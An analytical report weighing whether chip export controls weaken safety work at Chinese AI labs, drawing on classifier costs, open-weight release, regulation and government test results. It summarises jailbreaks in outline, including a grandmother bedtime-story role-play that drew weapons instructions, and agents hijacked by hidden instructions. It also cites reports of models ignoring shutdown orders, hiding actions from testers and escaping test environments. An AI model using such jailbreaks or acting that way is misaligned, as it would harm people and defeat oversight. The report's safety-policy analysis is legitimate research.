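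### Safety research needs more chips than testing

Safety research can use a lot of compute, for example to train models in new ways and see whether they become harder to misuse. OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to keeping very capable AI under control, over four years. Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Gan cites both. Few Chinese labs are likely to be near these levels, but a lab that tried to reach them would certainly have a harder time if it lost half its chips.

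How much safety research the lab would lose depends on how results vary with compute. Suppose the lab's chip supply halves but safety research keeps the same share. If results are proportional to compute, the lab loses half its safety results. If they grow with the square root of compute, as Gan's baseline assumes for capability research, it loses about 29 percent. For safety research, Gan assumes that learning depends on the share of compute and not the amount, so the lab would lose nothing. Nobody seems to have measured which of these assumptions is closest to the truth.

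A chip shortage could harm safety research more directly than other safety work, but only at labs that do a significant amount of this research. The leading Chinese labs treat safety mostly as compliance, so they may have little safety research to lose.

### Weaker safeguards on the running service

Some safeguards run every time a customer uses a model. An output classifier, for example, is a program, usually a smaller AI model, that checks a chatbot's answers and blocks harmful ones. It needs more computing power as the number of users grows, so it takes up chips that could otherwise serve paying customers.

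Safety classifiers used to need substantial extra compute. Anthropic's 2025 system, which checked both users' requests and the model's answers, increased compute use by 23 percent. A lab with no spare chips would have had to serve almost a fifth fewer requests to run it.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that needs much less compute. The first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on signals the chatbot already produces internally as it writes. The probe checks every conversation using almost no extra compute. It passes about 5.5 percent of the traffic to a classifier that uses more compute and helps decide whether to block the answer. The production system adds 3.5 percent as much compute as the previous generation did. If the previous generation added 23 percent, the new one adds about 0.8 percent. It also seems to work better. Over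 about 1,700 hours, testers whom Anthropic had asked to break the system made around 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness.

A lab short of chips therefore had a reasonable excuse for running weak safeguards in 2025, but that excuse is less reasonable now. The remaining expense is mostly staff work, because someone has to write the training data, fit the probe to the lab's own model and pay people to attack it.

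If the shortage were weakening safeguards, an insider would see managers reject a proposed classifier after calculating how many customers they could serve with the chips it would use. They might also see the lab switch to a lighter classifier at busy times. Outsiders could test for such a switch by sending the same harmful requests at peak hours and in the middle of the night. Chinese labs do struggle to meet demand from users. Mint describes slowdowns, usage limits and dropped connections at these labs, and Moonshot admitted that its Kimi K2 model was very slow a few days after launch.

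Chinese labs already screen out politically forbidden outputs on the same strained services. If they have enough compute for that, they could probably use another 0.8 percent to screen out help with weapons.

### Engineers busy with Huawei software

Most AI software runs on CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips. DeepSeek is moving its code libraries to CANN, Huawei's equivalent, according to Tom's Hardware. Engineers have to rewrite the code, check that it gives the same results, and tune it until it runs fast enough. While they do this, they can't build safety tests or maintain safeguards.

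Suppose a lab has 100 engineers who can do such work, ten of whom look after safety tools, and the move needs 30. If every team gives up the same proportion, seven people are left on safety tools. If managers instead spare the teams that build the next model and serve paying customers, there may be nobody left on safety tools.

Safety tools may also be among the first software that labs have to rewrite for Huawei chips. Paul Triolo, writing in Asia Society's report on the Shanghai conference, expects Moonshot and Alibaba to keep their largest training runs on Nvidia chips as long as they can. He thinks they would first move inference (running finished models) and the later stages of training to Huawei. Safeguards operate during inference, and labs do most of their safety training in those later stages. A probe like Anthropic's reads signals inside the model as it runs, so a lab would have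 to build it into the Huawei software.

An insider would see safety engineers reassigned to the move from Nvidia to Huawei chips, and tests that still run only on Nvidia machines. They might find that the lab had tested the Nvidia version of a model while its customers were using the Huawei version. Much of this would appear in staff lists and project schedules.

Since testing depends mostly on people, lost engineering time is a likelier cause of weak safety work than a shortage of test chips, and it can affect even labs that have plenty of Huawei chips. The disruption may fade once the new software works, and part of it would have happened without the US rules, since Beijing wants its companies to use domestic chips anyway. According to RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), limited compute forces Chinese companies to trade near-term progress on models against long-term resilience to sanctions. That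 trade-off doesn't include safety work, which could lose resources under either choice.

### Less money

A lab without enough chips can't serve everyone who wants to pay. Zhipu's cap on new sign-ups for its coding product is the clearest case, and DeepSeek's service has also degraded regularly, according to Asia Society. Lost sales shrink the lab's budget, and managers may then cut jobs that bring in no revenue, including safety jobs.

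The lost customers may be especially valuable. Text chatbots earn little inside China, so labs increasingly rely on foreign users for growth. But more chips might bring in less money than this suggests. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* points out that the open-weight models most Chinese labs release are very hard to make money from. If other companies can host the same model, a lab that got more chips would not win back every customer it had turned away.

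The money argument also fits Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax much better than it fits Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance or DeepSeek. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have other income to pay for safety staff. DeepSeek is partly state-owned, has no conventional business model and expects the state to support it, so its budget hardly depends on subscriptions.

At those companies, an insider would see budget papers linking a hiring freeze to sales lost for lack of capacity. The freeze should also affect other teams that bring in no revenue, such as long-term research. If managers froze only safety hiring, a lack of money would not fully explain it.

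### What insiders have said

The most quoted statement comes from Lin, who told a Beijing summit hosted by Tsinghua University and Zhipu on 10 January 2026 that "just fulfilling delivery requirements already consumes the vast majority of our compute". The translation in Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* has the same meaning. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, repeated the point on the same panel and asked for lighter delivery burdens so that researchers could work on breakthroughs.

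Lin was comparing Qwen with OpenAI and other American labs, which he said put huge amounts of compute into next-generation research, and complaining that Qwen couldn't do the same. He wasn't saying that Qwen had nothing left for safety. His comparison is believable, since Gan found in the 2026 accounts of a frontier lab that at least 73 percent of its compute spending went on things other than serving paying customers. But his complaint suggests that he would have spent extra chips on next-generation models.

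Lin did talk about safety elsewhere in the discussion, though he didn't connect it to chips. He said that models which decide for themselves what to do bring a bigger risk than content safety. He called this issue "behavioral safety" and said he worried less about models saying the wrong thing than about them doing the wrong thing. His remarks show that at least one senior person at Qwen had thought about something close to frontier risk.

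Other executives have also described the shortage without mentioning safety. Besides Tencent's warning of slower training and the DeepSeek founder's complaint about chip bans, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said that his company's shortfall in computing power could worsen over the next two years, according to Hindustan Times. Executives usually talk to investors and reporters about growth, so we can infer little about safety work from their silence.

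Only the people Asia Society met in Shanghai directly linked a shortage of chips to weaker safety work. Several of them argued that if the United States really cared about safety, it would let China have more compute, because labs short of resources are more likely to cut corners. They may know of such cases, but the published account doesn't name a lab or a skipped test. It also reports that developers find the existing safety rules burdensome, which suggests that some of them would do less safety work even with plenty of chips.

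### Hoop tests and smoking guns

Political scientists use a method called process tracing to judge evidence about a single case. They ask what traces each explanation would have left behind, then look for those traces.

A hoop test checks for something that must be true if the explanation is right. If a closed bridge made a commuter late, her route must normally cross that bridge. The explanation fails if her route doesn't cross it, but even if it does, she could still have been late because she overslept.

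A smoking-gun test, by contrast, strongly supports an explanation if it is passed but barely weakens it if it is failed. A photograph of the commuter in the queue for the tunnel, taken when she should have been at work, would be strong evidence that the closure delayed her. The lack of a photograph means very little, because perhaps nobody took one.

A good hoop test for a chip shortage is whether safety staff ever asked for chips and didn't get them. If they always got what they asked for, a lack of chips wasn't holding back their tests, although it could still have used up their time or money. A smoking gun would be a safety test that a lab cancelled for lack of chips and then ran as soon as more chips arrived.

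Lin's statement is neither of these. The Bayes factor shows how little it adds:

Bayes factor = chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of seeing it if the claim is false

Multiplying the prior odds of a belief by this factor gives the updated odds. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is an even chance that the shortage weakens safety work at a particular lab. The percentages below are invented to show how the method works.

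| Evidence | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Bayes factor | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A technical lead says delivery takes most of the compute | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 55% |
| Unnamed insiders say chip limits make labs cut corners | 70% | 50% | 1.4 | 58% |
| Records show refused requests for safety chips | 95% | 40% | 2.4 | 70% |
| Records show no refused requests | 5% | 60% | 0.08 | 8% |
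| Lab cancelled a test for lack of chips, then ran it when chips arrived | 10% | 0.5% | 20 | 95% |
| No such cancelled test turns up | 90% | 99.5% | 0.9 | 47% |

The first row has a factor close to 1 because the lab is short of chips in both cases, so a technical lead would complain about delivery either way. The cases differ in what the lab would do with more chips. One could argue for probabilities of 65 and 45 percent, but those would raise the belief only to 59 percent.

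Adding more statements of this kind doesn't help much. If the first two rows were independent, together they would raise the belief to 63 percent. They probably aren't, because people in a small industry hear and repeat the same complaints.

### The records that would help

Three kinds of internal record would be much more informative than interviews.

- **Compute allocation records** show how many chips each team got each week. They would reveal whether safety's share fell when the total did.
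- **Lists of planned and completed tests** show which tests the lab dropped, when, and for what stated reason.
- **Requests for chips** show what safety staff asked for and what managers answered.

A manager may write "no capacity" when refusing a request for chips because another project mattered more. A researcher should therefore look at what else the lab approved that week. If it refused 200 chips for a safety experiment and gave 2,000 to a new training run, its priorities were part of the reason. The shortage could still be part of it too, because with 2,200 chips to spare the lab might have done both. The only way to tell is to look at what the lab did when its supply grew.

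The labels in the records could also mislead. Gan points out that safety research is hard to tell apart from capability research and can itself make models more capable. A lab that wants to look responsible could label ordinary training work as safety research.

Insiders also have reasons to blame chips. Citing safety helps Chinese companies argue that they should be taken off US trade blacklists and allowed to buy more chips. Inside a lab, a manager may find it easier to blame the shortage than to admit that nobody wanted to run safety tests. Supporters of the chip rules have the opposite incentive. A statement deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's interest, such as an engineer at a Chinese lab saying that the chips were available and the lab skipped the tests anyway. Records that staff wrote for their own use, before anyone was arguing about the question, are even stronger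 evidence.

Labs are unlikely to share such records voluntarily. Company accounts may be a more realistic source for some of this information. Gan could calculate the 73 percent figure because a frontier lab's accounts separated its spending on serving paying customers from the rest. Zhipu is now listed in Hong Kong, so it could publish a similar breakdown for its investors. Unless that breakdown listed safety work separately, it would show only how much compute was left after serving customers.

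## Open-weight release and pressure to ship

Outsiders can see whether a lab publishes its models' weights and how often it launches a new model, but not how it divides its chips. Most leading Chinese labs publish weights, and the start-ups among them need frequent launches to attract investors. Either habit could weaken safety practice even at a lab with all the chips it wanted.

### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

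Requests to a closed model go to the developer's servers, so the developer can screen and log them, close the account of a person who keeps asking for help with malware, and take the model offline if it turns out to be dangerous. A lab that publishes the weights gives up all of these controls and can't get the copies back. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) includes the inability to recall copies as a one-time loss in its mathematical model of release policy.

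In October 2026, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). If the hackers were running their own copies, DeepSeek could not have cut them off.

When a developer releases a model's weights, users can run the model without system-level safeguards such as classifiers and account bans, which stay on the developer's servers. The released model still has its model-level safeguards, mainly training to refuse harmful requests. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government office that tests AI models, reports that users can remove those too.

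A lab might conclude that there is little point in training a downloadable model to refuse. Commey's model gives a reason to do it anyway. Experts strip out the refusals, but many casual users don't know how or don't bother:

casual misuse with refusals = (1 − δ) × casual misuse without them

Here δ is the share of casual misuse that the refusals deter. If δ is 60 percent, 100 attempts by casual users fall to 40, while the number of attempts by experts stays the same. Publishing weights therefore reduces the value of refusal training to a lab but does not eliminate it.

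When a lab publishes a model's weights, testing before release matters more because the lab can't fix the copies afterwards. So does removing dangerous material from the training data, since users can't unlock what the model never learned. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot both reduced the hacking abilities of recent models before releasing them. But removing dangerous data has limits. According to Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5*, a Moonshot model still came within a few points of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key hacking benchmark, even though Moonshot had removed such data.

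Open release can therefore explain missing monitoring and some of the weakness in refusals, but not why a lab doesn't publish its safety tests. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) compared four Chinese open-weight model families. DeepSeek's later, peer-reviewed paper on R1 included a 12-page safety report, and Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 had a section on safety evaluations. For Alibaba's Qwen3 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5, *Beyond DeepSeek* mentions only benchmark scores. All four labs published weights, and Alibaba, which had the most computing infrastructure, was not among those that reported safety tests.

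### American and Chinese models on the same tests

If open release were the main cause of weak safeguards, American open-weight models would be about as easy to misuse as Chinese ones. They would be much harder to misuse if the main cause were chip scarcity or something else specific to Chinese labs.

CAISI's tests come closest to this comparison. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* covers three DeepSeek models. CAISI also tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 that CAISI ran with the British government's AI Security Institute. In the table, a jailbreak is a prompt written to get round a model's refusals.

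| Chinese model | US models in the comparison | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | With a common jailbreak, it answered 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the US models | NIST |
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, GPT-5.5 | It refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten long exploit-building tasks, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models | CAISI |
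| Kimi K3 | Leading US models | It helped with exploit-building and offensive hacking without refusing | The Decoder |

Not every CAISI report tests safeguards. Its evaluation of CAISI's earlier Moonshot subject, Kimi K2 Thinking, measured only capability and political censorship.

 

In its refusal tests, CAISI ran the American closed models as the public gets them, with system-level safeguards switched on. It ran GLM-5.2 from the downloaded weights without any, as someone hosting the model would. The comparison is fair to a customer choosing between the two, but it mixes the lab's refusal training with the lack of a filter, which no downloadable model comes with. For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the system-level safeguards off. Running the refusal tests on those versions would separate the two by comparing trained refusals on both sides.

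The DeepSeek comparison includes one open-weight American model, OpenAI's gpt-oss. NIST doesn't give its score separately, but if the 8 percent is a simple average over all four American models, gpt-oss answered at most 4 × 8 = 32 percent of the requests, even if the other three answered none. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives a range of 5 to 12 percent for the American models on a similar measure. If gpt-oss falls in that range, it refused about as often as the closed models.

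Both figures are far below DeepSeek's 94 percent. If the jailbreak test included gpt-oss, publishing weights doesn't by itself make a model easy to jailbreak, at least until someone removes the refusals. But OpenAI has more chips, money and safety staff than DeepSeek, and it has different regulators, so the comparison can't show which of these explains the gap.

Chinese open-weight models also differ from one another in safety. Agents are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email, and an attacker can try to hijack one by hiding instructions in the material it reads. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model followed such instructions 12 times as often as agents based on American models. CAISI tried publicly known attacks on GLM-5.2 and none succeeded. The model also answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models. Its developer, Z.ai, publishes weights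 and has so few chips that it capped new sign-ups, yet it did better on these measures than other Chinese labs in a similar position.

These tests are small. CAISI used 30 requests to measure refusals of malicious hacking questions, so each request changes the score by more than three percentage points. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks, but a model that refuses 26 percent of such tasks would still refuse none in ten about 5 percent of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The tests also cover only three start-ups, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, and leave out the Chinese companies with the most chips.

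### One company, open and closed

Comparing two models from the same company keeps its chips, staff, funding and regulators the same. The easiest such test would be to send the same harmful requests to the downloaded and hosted versions of Z.ai's GLM-5.2. CAISI ran the downloaded version on its own servers and warns that the hosted version might behave differently.

If the hosted version refused many more harmful requests than the downloaded one, Z.ai would have system-level safeguards that users lose when they download the model, and open release would explain that part of the weakness. If both were equally weak, open release would not be the reason, but chip scarcity might be, since a classifier on the hosted service would use Z.ai's own chips. Nobody seems to have published this comparison.

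A second comparison is between Alibaba's open and closed Qwen models. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba introduced the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights, after years of publishing them for other Qwen models. The company can now monitor how people use the flagship and withdraw it if necessary. If the flagship's safeguards turn out to be much better than those on the open models, that would be evidence that open release is a cause of weak safety practice.

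The decision also counts against the simple explanation that chip scarcity pushes labs towards open release. If it did, Alibaba should have become more open as its shortage of computing power grew. But Alibaba can serve customers through its large cloud business, and the Chinese government had recently proposed restrictions on exporting AI with strong hacking abilities. Tencent removed some of those abilities from its Hy4 model in the same month that it reportedly lost a lease on 100,000 chips, so that improvement evidently did not require more chips.

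### Launching to stay in business

Ivan Su of the financial-services firm Morningstar told Hindustan Times that for a start-up without other income, "stalling out is an existential risk". Investors are paying heavily for Z.ai's future growth. According to CAISI, the company had revenue of $105 million in 2025, and by July 2026 the stock market valued it at about $65 billion, more than 600 times that amount.

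A manager at such a lab who has a finished model can have a good reason to cut testing short even if the chips for the tests are idle. If a rival launches while the lab spends three more weeks on testing, the lab's model may attract much less attention, and the next round of funding may be harder to raise.

Companies with other income face the pressure too. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026) describes a burst of launches around the Lunar New Year. Z.ai released GLM-5 on 11 February 2026, and Moonshot, ByteDance and Alibaba released upgraded models over the following weeks. In March an open-source agent program called OpenClaw became popular across China, and every major Chinese technology company launched its own version within days, which left little time to test software that acts on a user's behalf.

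If release pressure causes weak safety practice, we should expect labs to skip safety work that takes time, such as giving defenders a head start, whether or not that work uses chips. Z.ai warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. In Commey's model, such a head start works only if defenders act before the public release and before attackers get a similar model elsewhere.

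Commey assumes that attackers take about a year on average to find a substitute. If defenders need three months on average, the chance that a given defender is protected in time is:

chance = 4 ÷ (4 + 0.95) × (1 − e^(−(4 + 0.95) × t))

If defenders finish their work at a rate of 4 per year and attackers find a substitute at a rate of 0.95 per year, a one-month head start gives defenders a 27 percent chance of finishing within it and before attackers find a substitute. A six-month head start raises that chance to 74 percent. Waiting the extra five months uses almost no chips, but a start-up that needs to raise money may be unable to wait that long.

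The release-pressure explanation also predicts that a lab would do more safety work if it got more money but no more chips. Z.ai came close to meeting those conditions when it listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. GLM-5.2, released five months later, did better than other Chinese models on several of CAISI's tests, and Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 before release. But CAISI hadn't published a test of an earlier GLM model, so it isn't clear that Z.ai improved. A listing can also add to the pressure to release models, because shareholders expect growth.

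American labs have weakened safety commitments without facing chip export controls. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had seven outside reviewers grade nine AI companies in 2026. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models approached danger thresholds. The reviewers include prominent advocates of stronger AI regulation, but the changes to the pledges are on the public record.

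Competition therefore seems enough to make a lab weaken its promises. It doesn't explain the whole gap, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind still got the highest grades, while DeepSeek failed. xAI, which US chip rules don't restrict, and the French open-weight developer Mistral also failed.

### How scarce chips could cause both

Chip scarcity could encourage open release, because outside hosts can serve users that a lab doesn't have enough chips to serve itself. DeepSeek's V3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 are both openly available through Hugging Face, according to Mint.

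Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for a response to the chip rules among software developers by counting forks, the copies that developers make of a public code project to change it. Around major US policy events, forks of projects related to language models rose by 0.143 per project per week among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among American ones. The difference was greatest around the export controls.

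This fits the idea that chip rules make open models more attractive in China. But forks measure interest in models that labs have already published, not labs' decisions to publish. Jin and colleagues describe an association, and other news from the same weeks could have affected Chinese developers more than American ones.

A chip shortage could also add to release pressure, since a lab that trains fewer models depends more on each launch. Several labs have warned of delays since November 2026, though a delay can also leave more time for tests. In 2025 DeepSeek delayed a model because it lacked the chips to serve it well, according to Mint.

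If a shortage of chips pushes labs towards open release or rushed launches, these are partly mediators of the export controls' effect on safety practice, and a study that holds them fixed will underestimate that effect.

### A worked example

In an invented example, 20 labs each get a safety score out of 100, and half of them are short of chips. A chip shortage directly lowers a lab's score by 5 points, and publishing weights lowers it by 20.

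| | Closed labs | Open-weight labs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of chips | 6 labs, 60 points each | 4 labs, 40 points each | 52 |
| Short of chips | 2 labs, 55 points each | 8 labs, 35 points each | 39 |

The average gap is 13 points. If an analyst compares only open-weight labs, the gap is 40 − 35 = 5 points, and it is also 5 among closed labs. The other 8 points disappear because the comparison ignores the fact that more of the chip-short labs publish weights:

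total effect = direct effect + extra share that publishes × effect of publishing

13 = 5 + (0.8 − 0.4) × 20

This assumes that the shortage caused all the extra open release. Let p be the share of the chip-short labs that would have published their weights even with plenty of chips. The effect of the shortage is then:

total effect = 5 + (0.8 − p) × 20

If p is 0.4, the effect is the full 13 points. If p is 0.6 because some of the labs would have published for other reasons, the effect is 9 points. If p is 0.8, the shortage didn't change any lab's decision, and the effect is 5 points, which matches the comparison that holds open release fixed.

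Someone deciding whether to loosen the chip rules needs to know their total effect, while the direct effect shows whether more chips would help a lab that will publish its weights anyway.

Comparing only open-weight labs can also give the wrong estimate of the direct effect. Labs with plenty of chips that still publish weights may be the ones that worry least about misuse. If that attitude lowered their scores from 40 to 33, the chip-short labs, at 35, would look 2 points safer, even though the shortage lowers each one's score by 5 points.

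### Other reasons to publish weights

The evidence on p is mostly evidence about why labs publish. Several of the reasons have little to do with chips.

Open release helps a lab reach users and build a reputation. Meinhardt and colleagues report that researchers at Chinese labs see it as a way to gain credibility abroad, and that Chinese developers had 17.1 percent of Hugging Face downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, slightly more than American developers. Labs hope to sell other products later to the people who download their models. Some customers also want to run a model on their own computers, and at least 72 local government agencies in China had reportedly built DeepSeek models into their systems by March 2025. A lab would have reason to offer these customers weights even if it had spare chips.

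Competition matters too. The chief executive of the search company Baidu had been one of China's strongest defenders of closed models, but the company published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025. Meinhardt and colleagues attribute this to pressure from the success of other open models. Export controls could also have contributed, because Washington had restricted the H20 chip in April. Moonshot and Z.ai also published major open models in July, so both DeepSeek's success and the new restriction came shortly before a wave of open releases.

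The Chinese government has supported open-source AI since at least 2017, five years before the first chip rule. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) calls open-weight release a deliberate Chinese strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make other countries dependent. The committee is arguing for action against Chinese AI, so it has reason to emphasise a deliberate plan. Meinhardt and colleagues find that the state has mostly encouraged open release by creating favourable conditions, and has rarely subsidised it directly. They add that DeepSeek seems to have had little or no direct state support before its early success.

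State support and chip rules may also reinforce each other. Jin and colleagues find that Chinese policy documents link open AI to technological self-reliance, which the chip rules made more urgent. Open release that appears to result from government policy could therefore still be partly a response to the chip rules.

The value of p probably differs between labs. It should be high for Alibaba, which published weights for years although it had its own cloud to serve customers. It may be lower for Moonshot, whose service struggled within days of Kimi K2's launch. If Moonshot got more chips and then kept its best models closed, that might show how much lower. But a lab that had published weights to win users would also close its models once it had enough users, and the House committee says that Chinese labs have already begun to charge. Moonshot's reasons would be clearer if it closed its models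 soon after it got more chips, before its number of users had changed much.

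## Regulation, staff and company culture

Beijing encourages Chinese labs to publish their models and sets the requirements they must meet before offering a chatbot to the public. If labs do little more than the state requires, their safety practice should be strong only where a rule applies, whatever their chip supply. It should also change when the rules change, even if their chip supply does not.

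### What a public AI service has to do

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, cover services that a company offers to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could sway public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration. The measures don't apply to models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public there.

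Since November 2025, providers have also had to meet numerical targets. 24.KG's *Китай ужесточил регулирование искусственного интеллекта*, a Russian-language summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, gives two of them. At least 96 percent of the training data must count as safe, which rules out material about violence, discrimination or subverting the state, for example. Before launch, a chatbot must refuse at least 95 percent of the prompts likely to draw out forbidden answers. Alibaba and DeepSeek helped write these rules.

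Other duties apply after launch. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a Chinese-language legal survey, describes a rule from September 2025 that requires visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content. Most network operators must also report larger cybersecurity incidents within four hours. Penalties so far have mostly been for content or registration violations. In June 2025, for example, Shanghai's internet regulator summoned the makers of Zhumengdao, a companion chatbot whose characters had produced vulgar content.

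The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credits China's rules on labelling and incident reporting with giving Chinese firms stronger baseline accountability than Western firms on some indicators.

### What the state asks about frontier risk

Chinese officials describe frontier AI risk in strong terms. In September 2024 they published a framework that did not rule out future AI copying itself, gathering resources and competing with humans for control, according to Prothom Alo's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, treats some of this as already happening. It lists models that kept working after an order to shut down, hid what they had done from testers, or broke out of a test environment into real systems to improve their scores.

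The framework is guidance that TC260 hopes will build a consensus on good practice. It also lists foreign chip export controls as a security risk to the AI supply chain. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so an official can call these controls a safety problem without meaning that labs test their models less.

Binding rules require much less. China added an article on AI to its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that it sits in a chapter on state support for the field. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that the Chinese counterpart to the British and American safety institutes mainly represented China abroad and did not appear set up to test models. Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, has said that Chinese rules don't require regular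 red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. She thinks the system relies mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government.

The Chinese government began to require more of AI companies in 2026. Companies must now set up ethics committees to review AI projects, under measures described in Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). A May 2026 policy names "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents and requires developers to improve at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Regulators can hardly check whether a lab has improved without a test. China has begun drafting a mandatory standard for agents, which might provide one.

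Officials differ in how they rank AI risks. Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, warned on 1 September about models that break out of test environments and attack real systems. The same month, HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* summarized an article by the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, on six risks from AI. Chen's list puts political security first and cyberattacks second, and it includes other countries' technology controls but not loss of control over AI. A lab manager could reasonably conclude that political content still mattered most.

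### Strong content filters on the same chips

Researchers can also compare content safety with frontier safety inside one company, where both use the same chips. DeepSeek must meet a numerical standard for refusing forbidden prompts, but it faces no comparable standard for refusing to help a hacker.

Researchers at the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics, asked DeepSeek-R1 for dangerous information in the form of a bedtime story from a grandmother. With English-language jailbreaks, they easily got accurate instructions for making fentanyl, anthrax and napalm. The same kind of trick, which OpenAI had blocked long before, also worked on Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max. The researchers tested DeepSeek on its own website, where the company says it runs an extra risk-control system. The company therefore had enough chips to run a filter, but the filter didn't stop these requests.

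This result doesn't fit the regulatory explanation perfectly, because Chinese rules forbid illegal content of every kind. Perhaps labs prepare for the questions in the official test, which may include few English-language role-plays.

Content filters take little compute, so a lab with few chips could run one and still lack the compute to test for frontier risks. But a filter against help with weapons would take little compute too. Content safety also takes labour, since staff have to vet training data, write test prompts and deal with the regulator, and Chinese labs found people for this work when the law required it.

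A stronger version of the objection is that a shortage makes labs drop whatever safety work the law doesn't require. Suppose a lab uses 100 chips for safety work, 60 for content rules and 40 for frontier tests. If a shortage leads managers to cut 40, they will cut the frontier tests, because the lab could lose its licence to operate if it skipped the content work. The shortage would then be the reason for the cut, even though the rules affected which work was dropped. Evidence that labs still do content safety work can't alone rule this out.

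When labs neglect safety work that needs no chips and that the law doesn't require, this is better evidence of causes other than export controls, because a chip shortage gives labs no reason to drop that work. The clearest example is the risk frameworks that Chinese companies promised in Seoul. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that none of the Chinese signatories has kept its promise.

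Measures based on publication probably understate how much content testing Chinese AI companies do, and they may understate other testing too. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to only 31 of them, and only nine of those had results out by launch. The companies may have tested more models privately. A security assessment goes to the regulator, so a lab that tests only to satisfy the law has no reason to publish.

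The regulatory explanation also fits the United States poorly, because federal law there requires little of AI labs, but OpenAI and Anthropic have stronger safeguards than any Chinese lab. Weak rules can therefore explain weak practice at Chinese labs only if something else explains why those labs do no more than the rules require.

### The Academy's tests

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, launched a safety benchmark in April 2024. In July 2025 it published tests of 15 coding models: nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four from Zhipu (Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) summarizes the tests.

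| CAICT's risk rating | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Controllable | 1 |
| Low | 3 |
| Medium | 9 |
| High | 2 |

CAICT did not say which model got which rating, but the totals still reveal something about Alibaba, the company with the most computing infrastructure of the three. Eleven models rated medium or high, and only six of the 15 came from the other two companies:

11 − 6 = 5

At least five of Alibaba's nine coding models rated medium or worse, so having more chips than the other two companies was evidently not enough to make most of them safe.

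The result that would best support the chip explanation is that all four of the better-rated models were Alibaba's. If the ratings had nothing to do with the company, the chance of this would be:

(number of ways to choose 4 of Alibaba's 9) ÷ (number of ways to choose 4 of all 15) = 126 ÷ 1,365 ≈ 9%

Even this result would therefore be weak evidence that chips matter. The calculation also treats the models as unrelated, but several Qwen models probably share data and training methods.

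CAICT's other findings show that it focuses heavily on content. CAICT and Ant Group, the company behind the payment app Alipay, tested DeepSeek's R1 and found that 6 percent of the model's reasoning involved sensitive categories, which they called a new kind of content security risk.

The 2026 programme covers five areas, including coding models, AI smartphones and AI infrastructure. CAICT invited companies to register, planned tests for June and July, and promised to issue certificates and publish the results. This is closer to a quality mark than an inspection, since a lab that expects a bad result can choose not to register. CAICT looks mainly at ordinary product faults. So does a state-led benchmark begun in July, which addresses concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators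 target large model risks* (Chen, 2026).

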